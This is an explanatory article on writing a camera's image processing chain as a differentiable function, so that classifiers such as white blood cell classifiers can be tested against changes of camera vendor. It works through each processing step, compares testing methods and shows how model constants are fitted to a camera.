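# Differentiable models of camera image processing as a test of image classifiers

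## What happens between a scene and the image a classifier receives?

A digital camera measures light and then computes a picture from the measurements through a chain of steps in the camera or its software. Each manufacturer builds this chain differently, so the pictures differ in colour and sharpness. People cope easily with these differences, but an image classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images into categories, may handle them less well because all its examples may have come from one chain.

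A laboratory can check for this problem by collecting new images with another camera. It can also write the processing chain as a mathematical function, change the function to match the other camera, and recompute pictures from measurements it already has. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) develops this second method for microscope and drone images. The function it uses is differentiable, which means a computer can calculate how much a small change to a setting in the chain alters the picture and the classifier's answer.

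Suppose a hospital laboratory has trained a classifier to sort white blood cells into types (neutrophils, lymphocytes, monocytes and so on) from photographs of blood smears, which are thin films of stained blood on glass. The classifier works well there, and a second laboratory now wants to use it with a microscope that has a different vendor's camera.

### From the slide to the raw image

A condenser gathers light from a lamp onto the slide. The light then passes through the stained cells, which absorb some colours more than others. An objective and usually a further lens project an image of the cells onto the camera's sensor. The FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Digital Pathology Whole Slide Imaging Devices* (2016), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, covers the same parts for scanners that digitise tissue slides. Every lens spreads each point of light into a small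 spot, the point-spread function, so the image is slightly blurred when it reaches the sensor.

The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, usually one per pixel, which convert light into electrical charge. A photodiode measures how much light arrives but not its colour, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of colour filters over the grid. The usual arrangement is the Bayer pattern, which Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975 (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021, *Mobile Computational Photography*). Every block of four pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue. The filters' response to each wavelength, called the spectral sensitivity, depends on the make and model of the sensor, so the same red value from two cameras need not correspond to the same light.

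Reading out this grid gives the raw image, which has one brightness value per pixel, measured through the mosaic. On a screen it looks like a grey photograph with a fine grid over it. Cameras typically record each value with 10 to 14 bits, or 1,024 to 16,384 possible levels. The values also contain noise. Some comes from the electronics, and some is unavoidable because light arrives in discrete photons, whose number fluctuates even under a steady lamp.

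Some microscopes don't use a mosaic of colour filters. Oala and colleagues recorded blue, green and red through separate filters for their own blood-cell images, then discarded pixels from each colour to imitate a Bayer sensor.

### From the raw image to the finished image

The image signal processor (ISP), a dedicated chip or a piece of software, turns the raw image into a colour picture. The order of its steps varies somewhat between devices. The steps below follow the order that Oala and colleagues use.

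The first step, black level correction, subtracts the small positive number that a sensor outputs in complete darkness, when it should output zero. Demosaicing then estimates each pixel's two missing colours from neighbouring pixels with the right filters, so two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are interpolated. Interpolation is hardest at edges, such as the rim of a cell nucleus, where careless averaging produces blur or false colour.

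White balance scales the three colour channels so that "neutral surfaces appear neutral" (*Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*, 2025). On a blood smear, for example, the empty glass between the cells should appear white or grey, whatever the tint of the lamp. Colour correction multiplies each pixel's three values by a small matrix to convert them from the sensor's own colour space to a standard one.

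Sharpening raises the contrast at edges to counteract blur. It also raises the noise, so denoising follows, which smooths out random variation between neighbouring pixels. Too little denoising leaves the picture grainy, and too much removes fine detail, including the granules that haematologists use to recognise several types of white blood cell.

Gamma correction converts values proportional to light into a scale closer to perceived brightness. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), this also makes better use of the limited number of levels in the output file. Finally, compression, typically to JPEG, shrinks the file, usually by discarding some fine detail. Oala and colleagues leave compression out of their model because their images are small and other researchers had already studied its effect on classifiers.

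Real devices also replace the values of dead pixels and even out the fall-off of light towards the edges of the frame. Consumer cameras add tables that remap colours and tones for effect. There is no uniform rule for which steps belong to the camera. For example, the FDA guidance lists sharpening under the software a pathologist uses to view the slide, not under the scanner's own processing.

### Why vendors process the same raw image differently

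Most of these steps are meant to benefit people looking at the picture. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) describes their purpose as making images "more palatable for human vision", and *RAW-Adapter* (2025) notes that many of them put the look of the image ahead of its use to a machine. A picture meant to please or help a viewer has no single correct version. Delbracio and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, describe groups of "golden eye" experts who tune a camera's colour tables by judgement until the pictures have the look the brand wants. Some manufacturers sell the same camera with slightly more vivid colour settings in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America.

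Those are habits of the consumer market, and a microscope maker has less reason to make its subject look attractive. But it still tunes its images for the cytologist, who has to tell one cell from another by eye, and it still has to choose an algorithm for every step. With three options at each of the seven steps before compression, one raw image could turn into 2,187 different finished images, most of them differing only slightly in colour, brightness or blur.

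The second laboratory usually can't look up which of these its camera produces. Many of the algorithms are proprietary, and two manufacturers that buy the same processing chip can adjust it to give different results. The FDA asks makers of slide scanners to describe their white balance, colour correction and similar steps when they apply for approval, but buyers don't necessarily see those descriptions.

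### Acquisition shift

The raw image x is a grid of H by W numbers. The data model P is a function that describes the processing, and its output v = P(x) is the finished image, which has three such grids, one per colour. The task model T, here the blood-cell classifier, predicts a label T(v) from the finished image, which a tester can compare with the true label y.

The first laboratory trained the classifier T on pairs of P(x) and y. The second laboratory's camera applies a different function, P′, which would turn the same cell's raw image x into v′ = P′(x). Over many cells, replacing P with P′ changes the distribution of finished images but not the cells or their labels. The worrying cases are those where T(P(x)) equals y but T(P′(x)) does not.

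This is one form of acquisition shift, a change in the distribution of images caused by how devices capture and process them rather than by what they show. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) proposed the term in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. They treat an image as an imperfect measurement of an anatomy that nobody observes directly, and under acquisition shift the same anatomy yields different images. Their example is a model trained on scans from a strong research magnet and then used on scans from the weaker magnets of ordinary clinics. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) similarly defines it as a change in the function that leads from the unobserved scene to the image. Both definitions also cover changes in the lens and sensor, so they are broader than a switch from P to P′, which Oala and colleagues call dataset drift.

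Castro and colleagues distinguish acquisition shift from other changes that often accompany it. The second laboratory may serve older patients (population shift). Its cytologists may also draw the line between a young "band" neutrophil and a mature "segmented" one differently, so that the same cell gets another label (annotation shift). *A Hierarchical Ensemble Inference Pipeline for Robust White Blood Cell Classification* (Dai, Ng and Chen, 2026) lists staining protocols alongside scanner characteristics as causes of problems, and a paler stain alters the light before it reaches the lens. A real move between laboratories changes all of these together, whereas the step from P to P′ changes only one of them.

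The notation treats y as a fact about the cell, but cytologists label by looking at pictures, and a cytologist might occasionally label v′ differently from v. Keeping the label fixed therefore means assigning it once and carrying it over. The notation also suggests that P is constant, but the numbers inside it can differ from one slide to the next, because automatic white balance estimates the colour of the lamp from the picture itself and many denoising algorithms take the exposure settings into account. Most phones now merge a burst of raw frames into one photograph, so there is no single x to start from. A microscope camera that takes one exposure per image fits the notation much better.

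### Three ways of testing for it

Someone should test how the classifier behaves on images like v′ before the second laboratory relies on it. Oala and colleagues distinguish two established ways to do this, augmentation testing and catalogue testing, and add the data model as an alternative.

| Way of testing | What it needs | What it costs | What differs in the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation testing | Finished images with labels | Little beyond computing time | Whatever the tester adds, such as noise or blur |
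| Catalogue testing | Labelled images from other devices | Samples, instrument time and expert labelling for each device | Everything that differs between the devices, and often the samples too |
| Data model | Raw images with labels, and a description of the other camera's processing | Computing time, and the work of building the description | The processing only |

Augmentation testing is the easiest to set up. *WBCBench 2026* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that uses it, with 55,012 images of white blood cells from 493 patients at a single institution. To imitate a change of scanner or settings, the organisers degraded many of the finished images with blur, noise, and shifts in brightness, colour and gamma. They applied one to three of these operations for mild degradation, and three to five at stronger settings for extreme degradation. They left out JPEG compression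 and extra rotations to avoid unrealistic artefacts, but the paper does not link any of the remaining settings to a particular camera.

The method's weakness is that it adds noise after processing, whereas real noise enters at the sensor. Demosaicing then spreads each pixel's error to its neighbours, sharpening enlarges it, denoising removes part of it, and gamma correction stretches what remains in the dark regions. Noise added to v skips these steps, so possibly no camera could have produced the resulting image. Oala and colleagues call a test image physically faithful if some specified data model could have produced it from a real raw image, and augmentation doesn't guarantee this. A classifier that withstands heavy corruption may well withstand a new camera too, but the second laboratory can't learn from this test whether the classifier will withstand its own camera.

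Catalogue testing avoids the difficulty because every image in the catalogue came from a real device, but assembling the catalogue takes work. Chossegros, Delhommeau and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the generalizability of white blood cell classification with few-shot domain adaptation*, built one from ten existing datasets, using two for training and eight for adapting and testing the classifier. Other people had already taken and labelled the pictures, but the team still had to discard two further datasets, one of them small and with several annotation mistakes, and reduce the rest to six cell types so that the labels would match. A laboratory that starts from nothing has to prepare slides, photograph them on every device and pay experts to label the cells. The test cases are then fixed, and adding a new camera requires another round of collection.

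The datasets in a catalogue also differ in several ways at once. Two of the ten come from the same laboratory in Munich, but one shows bone marrow and the other circulating blood, and they also differ in camera, magnification, resolution and file format. If a classifier does worse on one of them, nobody can tell how much of the drop in performance is due to processing. Photographing the same slides under both microscopes would remove differences in patients and stain, but the lens, sensor and processing would still change together.

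With a data model, the first laboratory takes raw images of cells that it has already labelled, processes them with P′ instead of P, and gives the results to the classifier. The raw images are the same, so any change in the classifier's answers comes from the processing. Oala and colleagues say this saves days or even weeks of image collection, and the laboratory can try another P′ at any time.

The method requires two things that a laboratory may not have: raw images and the processing model P′. Large microscope vendors such as ZEISS and Hamamatsu allow access to raw images, but in practice most people work with processed ones. An archive of JPEGs can't replace the raw images, because processing destroys information and reconstruction methods recover it only approximately. Any image that P′ computes from a real raw image counts as physically faithful by definition, even if no camera on the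 market processes images that way. The test is therefore useful to a laboratory only to the extent that P′ resembles the processing in its own camera.

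## How is the processing chain written as a differentiable function?

Every step in the chain does simple arithmetic on pixel values, such as subtracting an offset, multiplying by a gain or averaging over neighbours. The formulas contain constants, including the size of the offset, the gain for each colour and the weights in the average. Oala and colleagues make the data model adjustable by treating these constants as inputs alongside the raw image x. The model becomes v = P(x, θ), where θ is the full list of constants.

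A small change to a constant in the second step alters that step's output, which alters the input to the third step, and so on to the classifier's answer. By the chain rule of calculus, the overall rate of change is the product of the rates at the individual steps. Programs for training neural networks, such as PyTorch, apply this rule automatically, because training requires knowing how each weight affects the error. *Integration of Physical Prior Knowledge in Machine Learning Imaging Workflows* (Aversa, 2024), a doctoral thesis by a lead author on the microscope and drone study, describes known formulas of this kind as a white-box model that can precede the black box of a neural network. Once the camera's steps are written in PyTorch, a single calculation can run backwards through the classifier and the camera steps.

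### The seven formulas

Oala and colleagues first divide the raw values by 65,535, the largest number that 16 bits can hold, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Each two-by-two block of the colour mosaic has red at the top left, blue at the bottom right and green in the other two corners. Suppose the microscope photographs a uniform grey patch, and the scaled values are 0.30 behind the red filters, 0.42 behind the green and 0.22 behind the blue. The chain should turn these unequal values into a neutral grey.

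Black level correction subtracts an offset b from each pixel, v = x − b, with a separate offset for each of the four positions in the block. If all four offsets are 0.02, the readings become 0.28, 0.40 and 0.20.

For demosaicing, the model copies the values into three separate grids, one per colour, and puts a zero wherever a grid has no measurement. It then moves a kernel, a small table of weights, across each grid. At every pixel it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products, an operation known as convolution. Ordinary bilinear interpolation uses these kernels:

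```
red and blue             green

1/4   1/2   1/4          0     1/4   0
1/2    1    1/2          1/4    1    1/4
1/4   1/2   1/4          0     1/4   0
```

At a pixel with a green filter, the green kernel keeps the measured value. At any other pixel it averages the four adjacent greens. The red kernel averages two reds at a pixel between them, and four at a pixel with reds at its corners. On the uniform patch these averages equal the measurements, so every pixel now has the values 0.28, 0.40 and 0.20.

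Oala and colleagues mistakenly swap the two kernels in their appendix, but their code has them the right way round, in *raw2logit/processing/pipeline_torch.py*. As printed, the kernels would double green everywhere and reduce red to half or zero at pixels without a red filter, leaving a grid over the grey patch. The *Bayer RAW* documentation page for Kornia, a separate library of image operations, describes the same scheme, with green coming from the four nearest green samples.

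White balance multiplies each colour by its own gain. Gains of 0.714 for red, 0.5 for green and 1 for blue bring all three channels of the patch to 0.20. Colour correction then multiplies the three values by a 3 × 3 matrix M, so the new red value is m₁₁R + m₁₂G + m₁₃B. If each row of M adds up to 1, a grey pixel keeps its value, and the patch stays at 0.20. Coloured pixels can leave the range from 0 to 1 at this step. For example, a matrix that subtracts some green from red can make the red value of a strongly green pixel negative.

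Before sharpening, the model converts the picture to YUV, a colour space that separates brightness from colour. Y is the brightness, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, while U and V hold the colour differences. The sharpening kernel is:

```
 0   -1    0
-1    5   -1
 0   -1    0
```

The sharpening step multiplies each pixel's value by five and subtracts the values of its four nearest neighbours, which changes nothing on a flat patch and exaggerates any difference at an edge. The denoising kernel is 5×5 and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a pixel. The centre has a weight of 0.619, the four nearest neighbours have 0.084 each, the four diagonal ones have 0.011 each, and the outer sixteen weights add up to 0.001. This blur is too weak to undo the sharpening. At a straight edge between brightness 0.4 and brightness 0.9, sharpening pushes the adjacent pixels to −0.1 and 1.4, and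 denoising brings them back only to 0.11 and 1.19.

After converting back to red, green and blue, the model sets every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. It then raises each value to the power 1/γ, where γ (gamma) is usually 2.2. The grey patch ends at 0.20^(1/2.2), or about 0.48 in all three colours, which is level 123 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The code differs from these formulas in a few ways. It sharpens and denoises only Y, whereas the formulas treat Y, U and V alike. It clips at 0.00001 instead of 0, so the darkest possible output is about 0.005. By default it also adds an eighth step, batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each colour channel to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the current batch of images. During training, this cancels the brightness change from multiplying all three gains by the same factor, apart from the effect on clipped pixels. During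 prediction, PyTorch uses stored averages instead, so the brightness change does reach the classifier.

### Twelve fixed pipelines

Oala and colleagues use two versions of the chain. One, the static data model, consists of textbook algorithms. A tester can swap the algorithms in three of its seven steps but cannot tune any of them using gradients.

For demosaicing, the tester can choose bilinear interpolation or one of two more elaborate methods, Malvar (2004) and Menon (2007). All three come from the Python package Colour - Demosaicing. For sharpening, the tester can choose the kernel above or unsharp masking, which blurs a copy of the picture, subtracts it from the original and adds the difference back to the original. For denoising, the options are the bell-shaped blur and a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of the nine values in the three-by-three block around it.

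Three demosaicers, two sharpeners and two denoisers make twelve pipelines. Oala and colleagues label each with three abbreviations in the order of the steps: bi, ma or me for the demosaicer; s for the sharpening filter or u for unsharp masking; and ga for the Gaussian blur or me for the median filter. For example, "me,s,me" begins with Menon's method and ends with a median filter. One passage in their discussion of the drone images swaps the names of Malvar and Menon relative to this key.

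All twelve pipelines use the same offsets, gains, colour matrix and gamma. Their demosaicers, sharpeners and denoisers all leave uniform areas unchanged, so the grey patch comes out at 0.48 in every pipeline. The outputs differ only at edges, in fine texture and in noise. Real vendors' pipelines vary more, because vendors also tune colour and tone.

### One adjustable pipeline

The parametrized data model keeps a single algorithm for each step and makes its constants adjustable.

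| Step | Adjustable numbers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Black level correction | One offset for each position in the two-by-two block | 4 |
| Demosaicing | Three kernels of 3 × 3 | 27 |
| White balance | One gain per colour | 3 |
| Colour correction | One matrix of 3 × 3 | 9 |
| Sharpening | One kernel of 3 × 3 | 9 |
| Denoising | One kernel of 5 × 5 | 25 |
| Gamma correction | The exponent γ | 1 |
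| Total | | 78 |

The total is tiny compared with the 11.2 million weights of the blood-cell classifier, and each number belongs to a step with a known purpose. The same code file also includes a neural network that can replace the formulas, but using it loses this advantage.

The number of adjustable values in the code depends on how it handles demosaicing. The other six steps have 51 between them, and a gradient can change only these if the program holds the demosaicing kernels fixed. Otherwise the total is 132, not 78, because the code sets up demosaicing as a general convolution from three colours to three colours, with 81 weights. The extra weights would let the red measurements influence the green estimate, for example, which the paper's formulas rule out.

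The 78 numbers describe fewer than 78 independent properties of a camera, because different values can produce the same pictures. For example, doubling the red gain and halving the first column of the colour matrix leaves every picture unchanged, as does doubling all the sharpening weights and halving all the denoising weights. Nobody could therefore recover the individual values from the pictures alone, but the output still has a derivative with respect to each number.

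The name of each step describes only its starting parameter values. The formulas don't require the 25 denoising weights to stay positive or add up to 1, so a gradient search can turn the denoising kernel into a second sharpening kernel, or into one that brightens the whole picture. A tester who wants the kernel to remain a denoiser has to add those constraints.

The offsets, gains and matrix for a particular camera start from values that Oala and colleagues store with each dataset. Without such values, the code starts with offsets of 0, gains of 1 and a matrix that leaves colours unchanged.

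### What a wrong black level does to the picture

The grey patch is simple enough to differentiate by hand. Assume that the colour matrix leaves the three channels separate. Sharpening and denoising change nothing on a flat area, so the whole chain reduces to

v = u^(1/γ), with u = w(x − b),

where w is the white-balance gain and u is the value just before gamma correction. The rate at which the finished value changes with the offset b is

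dv/db = −(w/γ) · u^(1/γ − 1).

The minus sign means subtracting more makes the picture darker. With γ = 2.2, the exponent 1/γ − 1 is about −0.55, so the slope steepens as u decreases. For a gain of 1, the slope is about −1.1 at u = 0.20 and about −5.6 at u = 0.01.

If the offset is too high by 0.002, or 131 counts on the 16-bit scale, the finished value falls by half a grey level out of 255 where u is 0.20 and by three levels where u is 0.01. Small errors in the black level therefore matter most in the dark parts of a picture. On a blood smear, these include the stained nuclei, whose shape and texture help to identify the cell. The lamp and the exposure affect how dark the nuclei are, and in dim light more of the picture falls on the steep part of the curve. Oala and colleagues recorded each of their 940 microscope images at six light intensities.

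An error in the offset also changes the colour, because the slope contains the gain. If all four offsets are 0.01 too high, the grey patch loses about 0.008 in red, 0.006 in green and 0.011 in blue, which gives it a faint yellow-green tint. An error in gamma has a more even effect. Raising γ from 2.2 to 2.4 brightens the picture by eight levels at u = 0.20 and by six at u = 0.01, and leaves white unchanged.

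*BurstGP* (Huo, Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) differentiates an ISP analytically to run it backwards, from finished colours to values proportional to light. It reports that the inversion is unstable in near-dark pixels, where the gamma curve has the same steep slope. Its chain also contains a tone curve, 3x² − 2x³, which is flat at both ends. If such a curve follows gamma correction, the slope for the black level falls from 5.6 to 3.6 at u = 0.01 and rises from 1.1 to 1.6 at u = 0.20. Dark regions are still more sensitive, but by a factor of about two instead of five. The exact figures therefore hold for the chain of Oala and colleagues and not for cameras in general.

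### Steps that resist differentiation

Clipping has no derivative at exactly 0 or 1, where its graph has a corner. Oala and colleagues assume that no pixel lands on either value, which is reasonable for measurements with many possible levels. Values below 0 or above 1 cause the practical difficulty, because the slope there is zero. The pixel that reached 1.19 on the bright side of the edge is clipped to 1, and it stays at 1 after a small change in the black level or the gains. It therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, even though a larger change could bring it back into range. On a blood smear, this is most likely to happen in the bright glass around the cells. Huo and colleagues name clipping, tone mapping and gamma among the main reasons why nobody can invert an ISP exactly.

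JPEG compression would be harder to differentiate. It divides the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Rounding has a slope of zero except where it jumps from one value to the next, so it would block the gradient for every earlier step. Programmers usually get around this by ignoring the rounding when they calculate the gradient. Oala and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving compression out. Their model also omits the rounding to 256 levels that a camera does when it saves an ordinary picture.

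The median filter is a different case, because a gradient can pass through it. Its output equals one of the nine values in the block, so the rate of change is 1 for that pixel and 0 for the other eight, until a change in the values makes another pixel the median. But the filter has no constant to adjust. Its only setting is the width of the block, which can't be changed gradually because the next size after three pixels is five.

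No choice of the 25 denoising weights can imitate the median filter either. If a picture is black except for a single white pixel, the median filter removes that pixel because the other eight values in any block containing it are black. A convolution turns the white pixel into a copy of its own kernel, so it could remove the pixel only if all its weights were zero, which would turn every picture black.

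Menon's demosaicing raises a further problem because its output can jump. Colour - Demosaicing's *Source code for colour_demosaicing.bayer.demosaicing.menon2007* identifies the method as directional filtering with an "a posteriori decision". It estimates the missing green values once along the rows and once along the columns, then picks the better direction at each pixel so that it averages along an edge and not across it. While the choice stays the same, the output varies smoothly with the raw image. Where the two directions are nearly tied, a tiny change in the raw image can flip the choice, and the gradient does not capture the resulting jump.

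Malvar's method involves no such choice. Ecosyste.ms' *pytorch-debayer* lists a PyTorch version that consists of 5×5 convolutions. The method is as easy to differentiate as bilinear interpolation, but it needs kernels that are larger than those in the parametrized model, mix the colours, and vary with the pixel's position in the mosaic.

### Only one of the twelve fits

Oala and colleagues require the parametrized model, with suitable constants, to reproduce exactly one configuration of the static model, bi,s,ga, which combines bilinear interpolation, the sharpening filter and the Gaussian blur. Each of these steps is a convolution with a kernel of the right size, so its weights can serve as the starting values. The other eleven pipelines each contain at least one step that is not such a convolution.

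| Demosaicing | Sharpening filter, Gaussian | Unsharp masking, Gaussian | Sharpening filter, median | Unsharp masking, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | bi,s,ga: exact | bi,u,ga: larger kernels | bi,s,me: impossible | bi,u,me: impossible |
| Malvar | ma,s,ga: larger kernels | ma,u,ga: larger kernels | ma,s,me: impossible | ma,u,me: impossible |
| Menon | me,s,ga: impossible | me,u,ga: impossible | me,s,me: impossible | me,u,me: impossible |

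The three pipelines marked "larger kernels" apply fixed weights up to the point of clipping, but they use pixels farther away than the parametrized model allows. In that model, a finished pixel depends on raw pixels at most four rows or columns away: one through demosaicing, one through sharpening and two through denoising. Malvar's demosaicing method reaches two pixels instead of one, which raises the total to five. Unsharp masking reaches farther than the model's sharpening kernel because it normally blurs over several pixels. Enlarging the model's kernels could bring these three pipelines into it. The remaining eight contain a median filter, Menon's method or both, so no set of fixed weights can reproduce them.

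Even for bi,s,ga, the match is exact only in theory, because the two versions of the code fill in missing neighbours at the image border differently. A check in the code prints the size of the difference for this one pipeline, but the developers commented out the line that would have required the two results to agree.

The other eleven pipelines are still usable as test cases, because their output is physically faithful and running a classifier on it requires no gradient. In the example commands in *raw2logit*, the repository that contains the code, the experiment that swaps pipelines uses the static version, while the two that need gradients use the parametrized one. Swapping pipelines changes how edges and noise are treated, including by methods that no kernel can imitate, but doesn't vary colour or brightness. A gradient search can vary colour, brightness and the kernels, but it starts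 from bi,s,ga and can't reach eight of the other pipelines.

A programmer could narrow this gap without making every algorithm adjustable. White balance, colour correction and gamma come after demosaicing, so the gradient for their constants doesn't have to pass through the demosaicer. Menon's method could therefore replace bilinear interpolation, and only the black level, which comes before demosaicing, would have a gradient that misses the jumps. A median filter could also stay in the chain, since gradients pass through it.

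The order of the steps is also part of the model, and none of the 78 numbers controls it. For example, averaging two neighbouring values of 0.01 and 0.20 and then applying gamma gives 0.36, while applying gamma first gives 0.30, about fifteen grey levels darker. Oala and colleagues wrote the code so that users can rearrange the steps, but each arrangement is a separate model, and gradient descent can't move from one to another. Some newer designs have no such sequence. *Beyond RGB* (Gamrian, 2025) proposes an object detection system that applies several ISP operations to the raw image in parallel and then combines the results.

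The parametrized model can come close to the second laboratory's camera everywhere in the picture if that camera interpolates with fixed weights over a small neighbourhood and applies its processing steps in the same order as the model. If the camera instead chooses an interpolation direction at each pixel, as Menon's method does, the model can still match the colours and tones of flat areas but can only approximate edges and fine detail, such as the rim of a nucleus or the granules inside a cell.

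## How is such a model fitted to one vendor's processing?

The second laboratory doesn't know the constants in its camera's processing, but it can estimate them from examples. If the camera can save a raw image and a finished image from the same exposure, the laboratory photographs some slides and collects pairs (x₁, v₁), (x₂, v₂) and so on. It then looks for the constants that bring the model's output as close as possible to the camera's:

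θ* = arg min Σᵢ ℓ(P(xᵢ, θ), vᵢ)

The loss ℓ measures how much two pictures differ, for example by the squared difference averaged over all pixels. θ* is the list of constants that minimizes the total loss over all pairs. Because P is differentiable, a computer can calculate how the total loss changes with each constant, move every constant slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeat. The fitted model then replaces P′, the second camera's processing.

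The pairs need no labels, because the classifier is not used in the fitting. Labels are needed only afterwards, when the first laboratory runs its own labelled raw images through the fitted model. Running one device's raw images through a model of another device's processing is called emulation.

Oala and colleagues did not fit their model to any vendor's camera. They processed 1,488 raw images with the twelve static pipelines to produce 17,856 finished images, but these pipelines combine textbook algorithms and none imitates a particular product. Most of the evidence on fitting models to real cameras comes from photography research, where the aim is usually to make pictures look better.

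### Fitting four colour patches

Suppose the laboratory photographs a chart of uniform colour patches. Demosaicing, sharpening and denoising change nothing on such patches, and a frame taken with the lamp off gives the black level. This leaves the three white-balance gains, the colour matrix and gamma. If u holds a patch's three raw values after black level correction, the finished colour is

v = (M W u)^(1/γ),

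where M is the colour matrix and W is a matrix with the three gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Here are four patches from an invented camera, with the values in the order red, green, blue:

| Patch | Raw values u | Finished values v | v to the power 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light grey | 0.28, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.511, 0.511, 0.511 | 0.200, 0.200, 0.200 |
| Dark grey | 0.07, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.287, 0.287, 0.287 | 0.050, 0.050, 0.050 |
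| Red | 0.28, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.584, 0.196, 0.287 | 0.275, 0.020, 0.050 |
| Blue | 0.07, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.174, 0.367, 0.561 | 0.015, 0.090, 0.250 |

The light grey patch has four times the raw values of the dark grey one. The gains and the matrix preserve this ratio, whatever their values, and gamma correction turns it into 4^(1/γ). The finished values have a ratio of 0.511/0.287 = 1.78, so γ = ln 4 / ln 1.78, or about 2.4.

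Raising the finished values to the power 2.4 undoes the gamma correction and gives the last column. The remaining relationship is linear, with a single matrix A = MW that turns the raw values into those in the last column. For the red output, three of the patches give three equations:

```
0.28 a1 + 0.40 a2 + 0.20 a3 = 0.200    (light grey)
0.28 a1 + 0.10 a2 + 0.05 a3 = 0.275    (red)
0.07 a1 + 0.20 a2 + 0.20 a3 = 0.015    (blue)
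```

The solution is a₁ = 1.071, a₂ = −0.2 and a₃ = −0.1. Doing the same for the green and blue outputs completes the matrix:

```
       1.071   -0.200   -0.100
A  =  -0.143    0.700   -0.200
       0.000   -0.250    1.500
```

A real fit uses more patches (common charts have 24) and minimises the total error, because noise and rounding prevent any set of constants from matching every patch exactly. Extra grey patches also test the model. If they don't lie on a single power curve, the camera uses a different tone curve and the model needs another formula for it.

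### Different constants, identical pictures

The patches determine A, but not how the camera divides it between white balance and colour correction. Gains of 0.714, 0.5 and 1 produce it together with this matrix:

```
       1.5   -0.4   -0.1
M  =  -0.2    1.4   -0.2
       0.0   -0.5    1.5
```

Gains of 1, 1 and 1 give the same result if the colour matrix is A, because the matrix can offset any change in the gains. This is also true of the model of Oala and colleagues.

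The usual solution is to require each row of M to add up to 1, so that colour correction leaves grey unchanged. Only the gains 0.714, 0.5 and 1 meet this requirement, but it is a convention and does not determine how the vendor's chip actually divides the processing between the gains and M.

Photographing the chart under a second lamp helps a little. If the camera changes its gains and keeps its matrix, comparing the two products of matrix and gains shows the factor by which each gain changed, but not the gains themselves. Cameras may also change the matrix. Zhao, Punnappurath and colleagues (2025), in *Edit-aware RAW Reconstruction*, describe a colour matrix that depends on the light and lies between two factory-calibrated ones. They also note that raw files in the DNG format are a simpler source of information. These files record the camera's own estimate of the colour of the light, from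 which the gains can be calculated.

Successive filters raise the same problem. A 3×3 sharpening kernel followed by a 5×5 denoising kernel acts like one 7×7 kernel, and a fit to finished pictures can recover only the combination. The 5×5 blur in the model of Oala and colleagues equals two successive 3×3 blurs, one with a central weight of 0.62 that does nearly all the smoothing and one with a central weight of 0.99 that does almost none. A fit could therefore put the strong blur into the sharpening step, and the actual sharpening, combined with the weak blur, into the denoising step. The pictures would be identical away from the image border.

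This matters to a tester who wants to know which step harms the classifier, though not for emulation, which needs only the right output images. If the two steps are swapped as above, a tester who weakens "denoising" to see whether the classifier improves is actually weakening the sharpening.

*FujinSplat* (Chang, Cui and Liu, 2026), a method for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs taken through smoke, includes a colour operation with 573 coefficients. To measure how far equally good fits can disagree, Chang, Cui and Liu fitted this operation to each of two image pairs five times from random starting points. On the image used for fitting, the five results differed by roughly 4 to 14 levels out of 255, which was less than their typical distance from the target. But their coefficients had little in common, with a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.44, where 1 means the same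 direction.

On a grid of colours covering the whole range, however, the same fits differed by about 28 to 46 levels. Many of those colours did not occur in the fitted image, so it did not constrain how the fits rendered them. This ambiguity can harm emulation, unlike the exchange of gains for matrix entries, which leaves every picture unchanged. If the purple of a stained nucleus is missing from the fitted images, a fit may render it in any of several ways. The second laboratory should therefore include blood smears among its pairs and not rely on a colour chart alone.

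### Measuring the fit

Researchers usually report the quality of a fit as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pictures with values between 0 and 1 it is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the fitted picture and the real one. A higher figure means a closer fit, and 6 more decibels halve the typical error. At 25 dB the typical error is about 14 levels out of 255, at 30 dB about 8, and at 40 dB between 2 and 3. Merely rounding a picture to 256 levels would give 59 dB.

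A second common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two pictures. Identical pictures score 1.

Neither number translates into classifier accuracy. A picture that is 14 levels too bright everywhere has the same PSNR as one with random noise of 14 levels, but a classifier may get the brighter picture right and the noisy one wrong. The PSNR also has to be compared with the difference between the two laboratories' cameras. If they render the same raw image 15 levels apart, a fit that misses by 14 levels has captured very little of that difference. A useful report would give both the fit's error and the difference between the cameras, and would check the predicted accuracy against pictures from the real device.

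### Calibrating conventional steps

The most direct way is to keep recognisable processing steps and fit their constants. Chang and colleagues do this before they deal with the smoke. For each of eight scenes, they fit a separate model that turns the camera's raw images into the camera's own finished pictures, smoke included, using about 24 image pairs per scene (195 in total).

Their model begins with exposure, white balance and a 3×3 colour matrix, like the small example above. It then adds tone curves and a three-dimensional lookup table, which stores output colours for a grid of input colours and interpolates between them. The finest grid has 33 levels per channel and accounts for 107,811 of the model's 111,547 adjustable numbers. Such a table can reproduce hand-tuned colour styles that a 3×3 matrix cannot, such as deepening blues without changing skin tones.

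There are so many numbers to fit and so few pictures that most grid points have little or no data. Chang and colleagues therefore add penalties that keep the table and curves smooth, and they start from an earlier calibration. The fit takes only 500 steps and uses a loss that is mainly the mean squared difference, with smaller terms for the absolute difference and the average colour of small patches.

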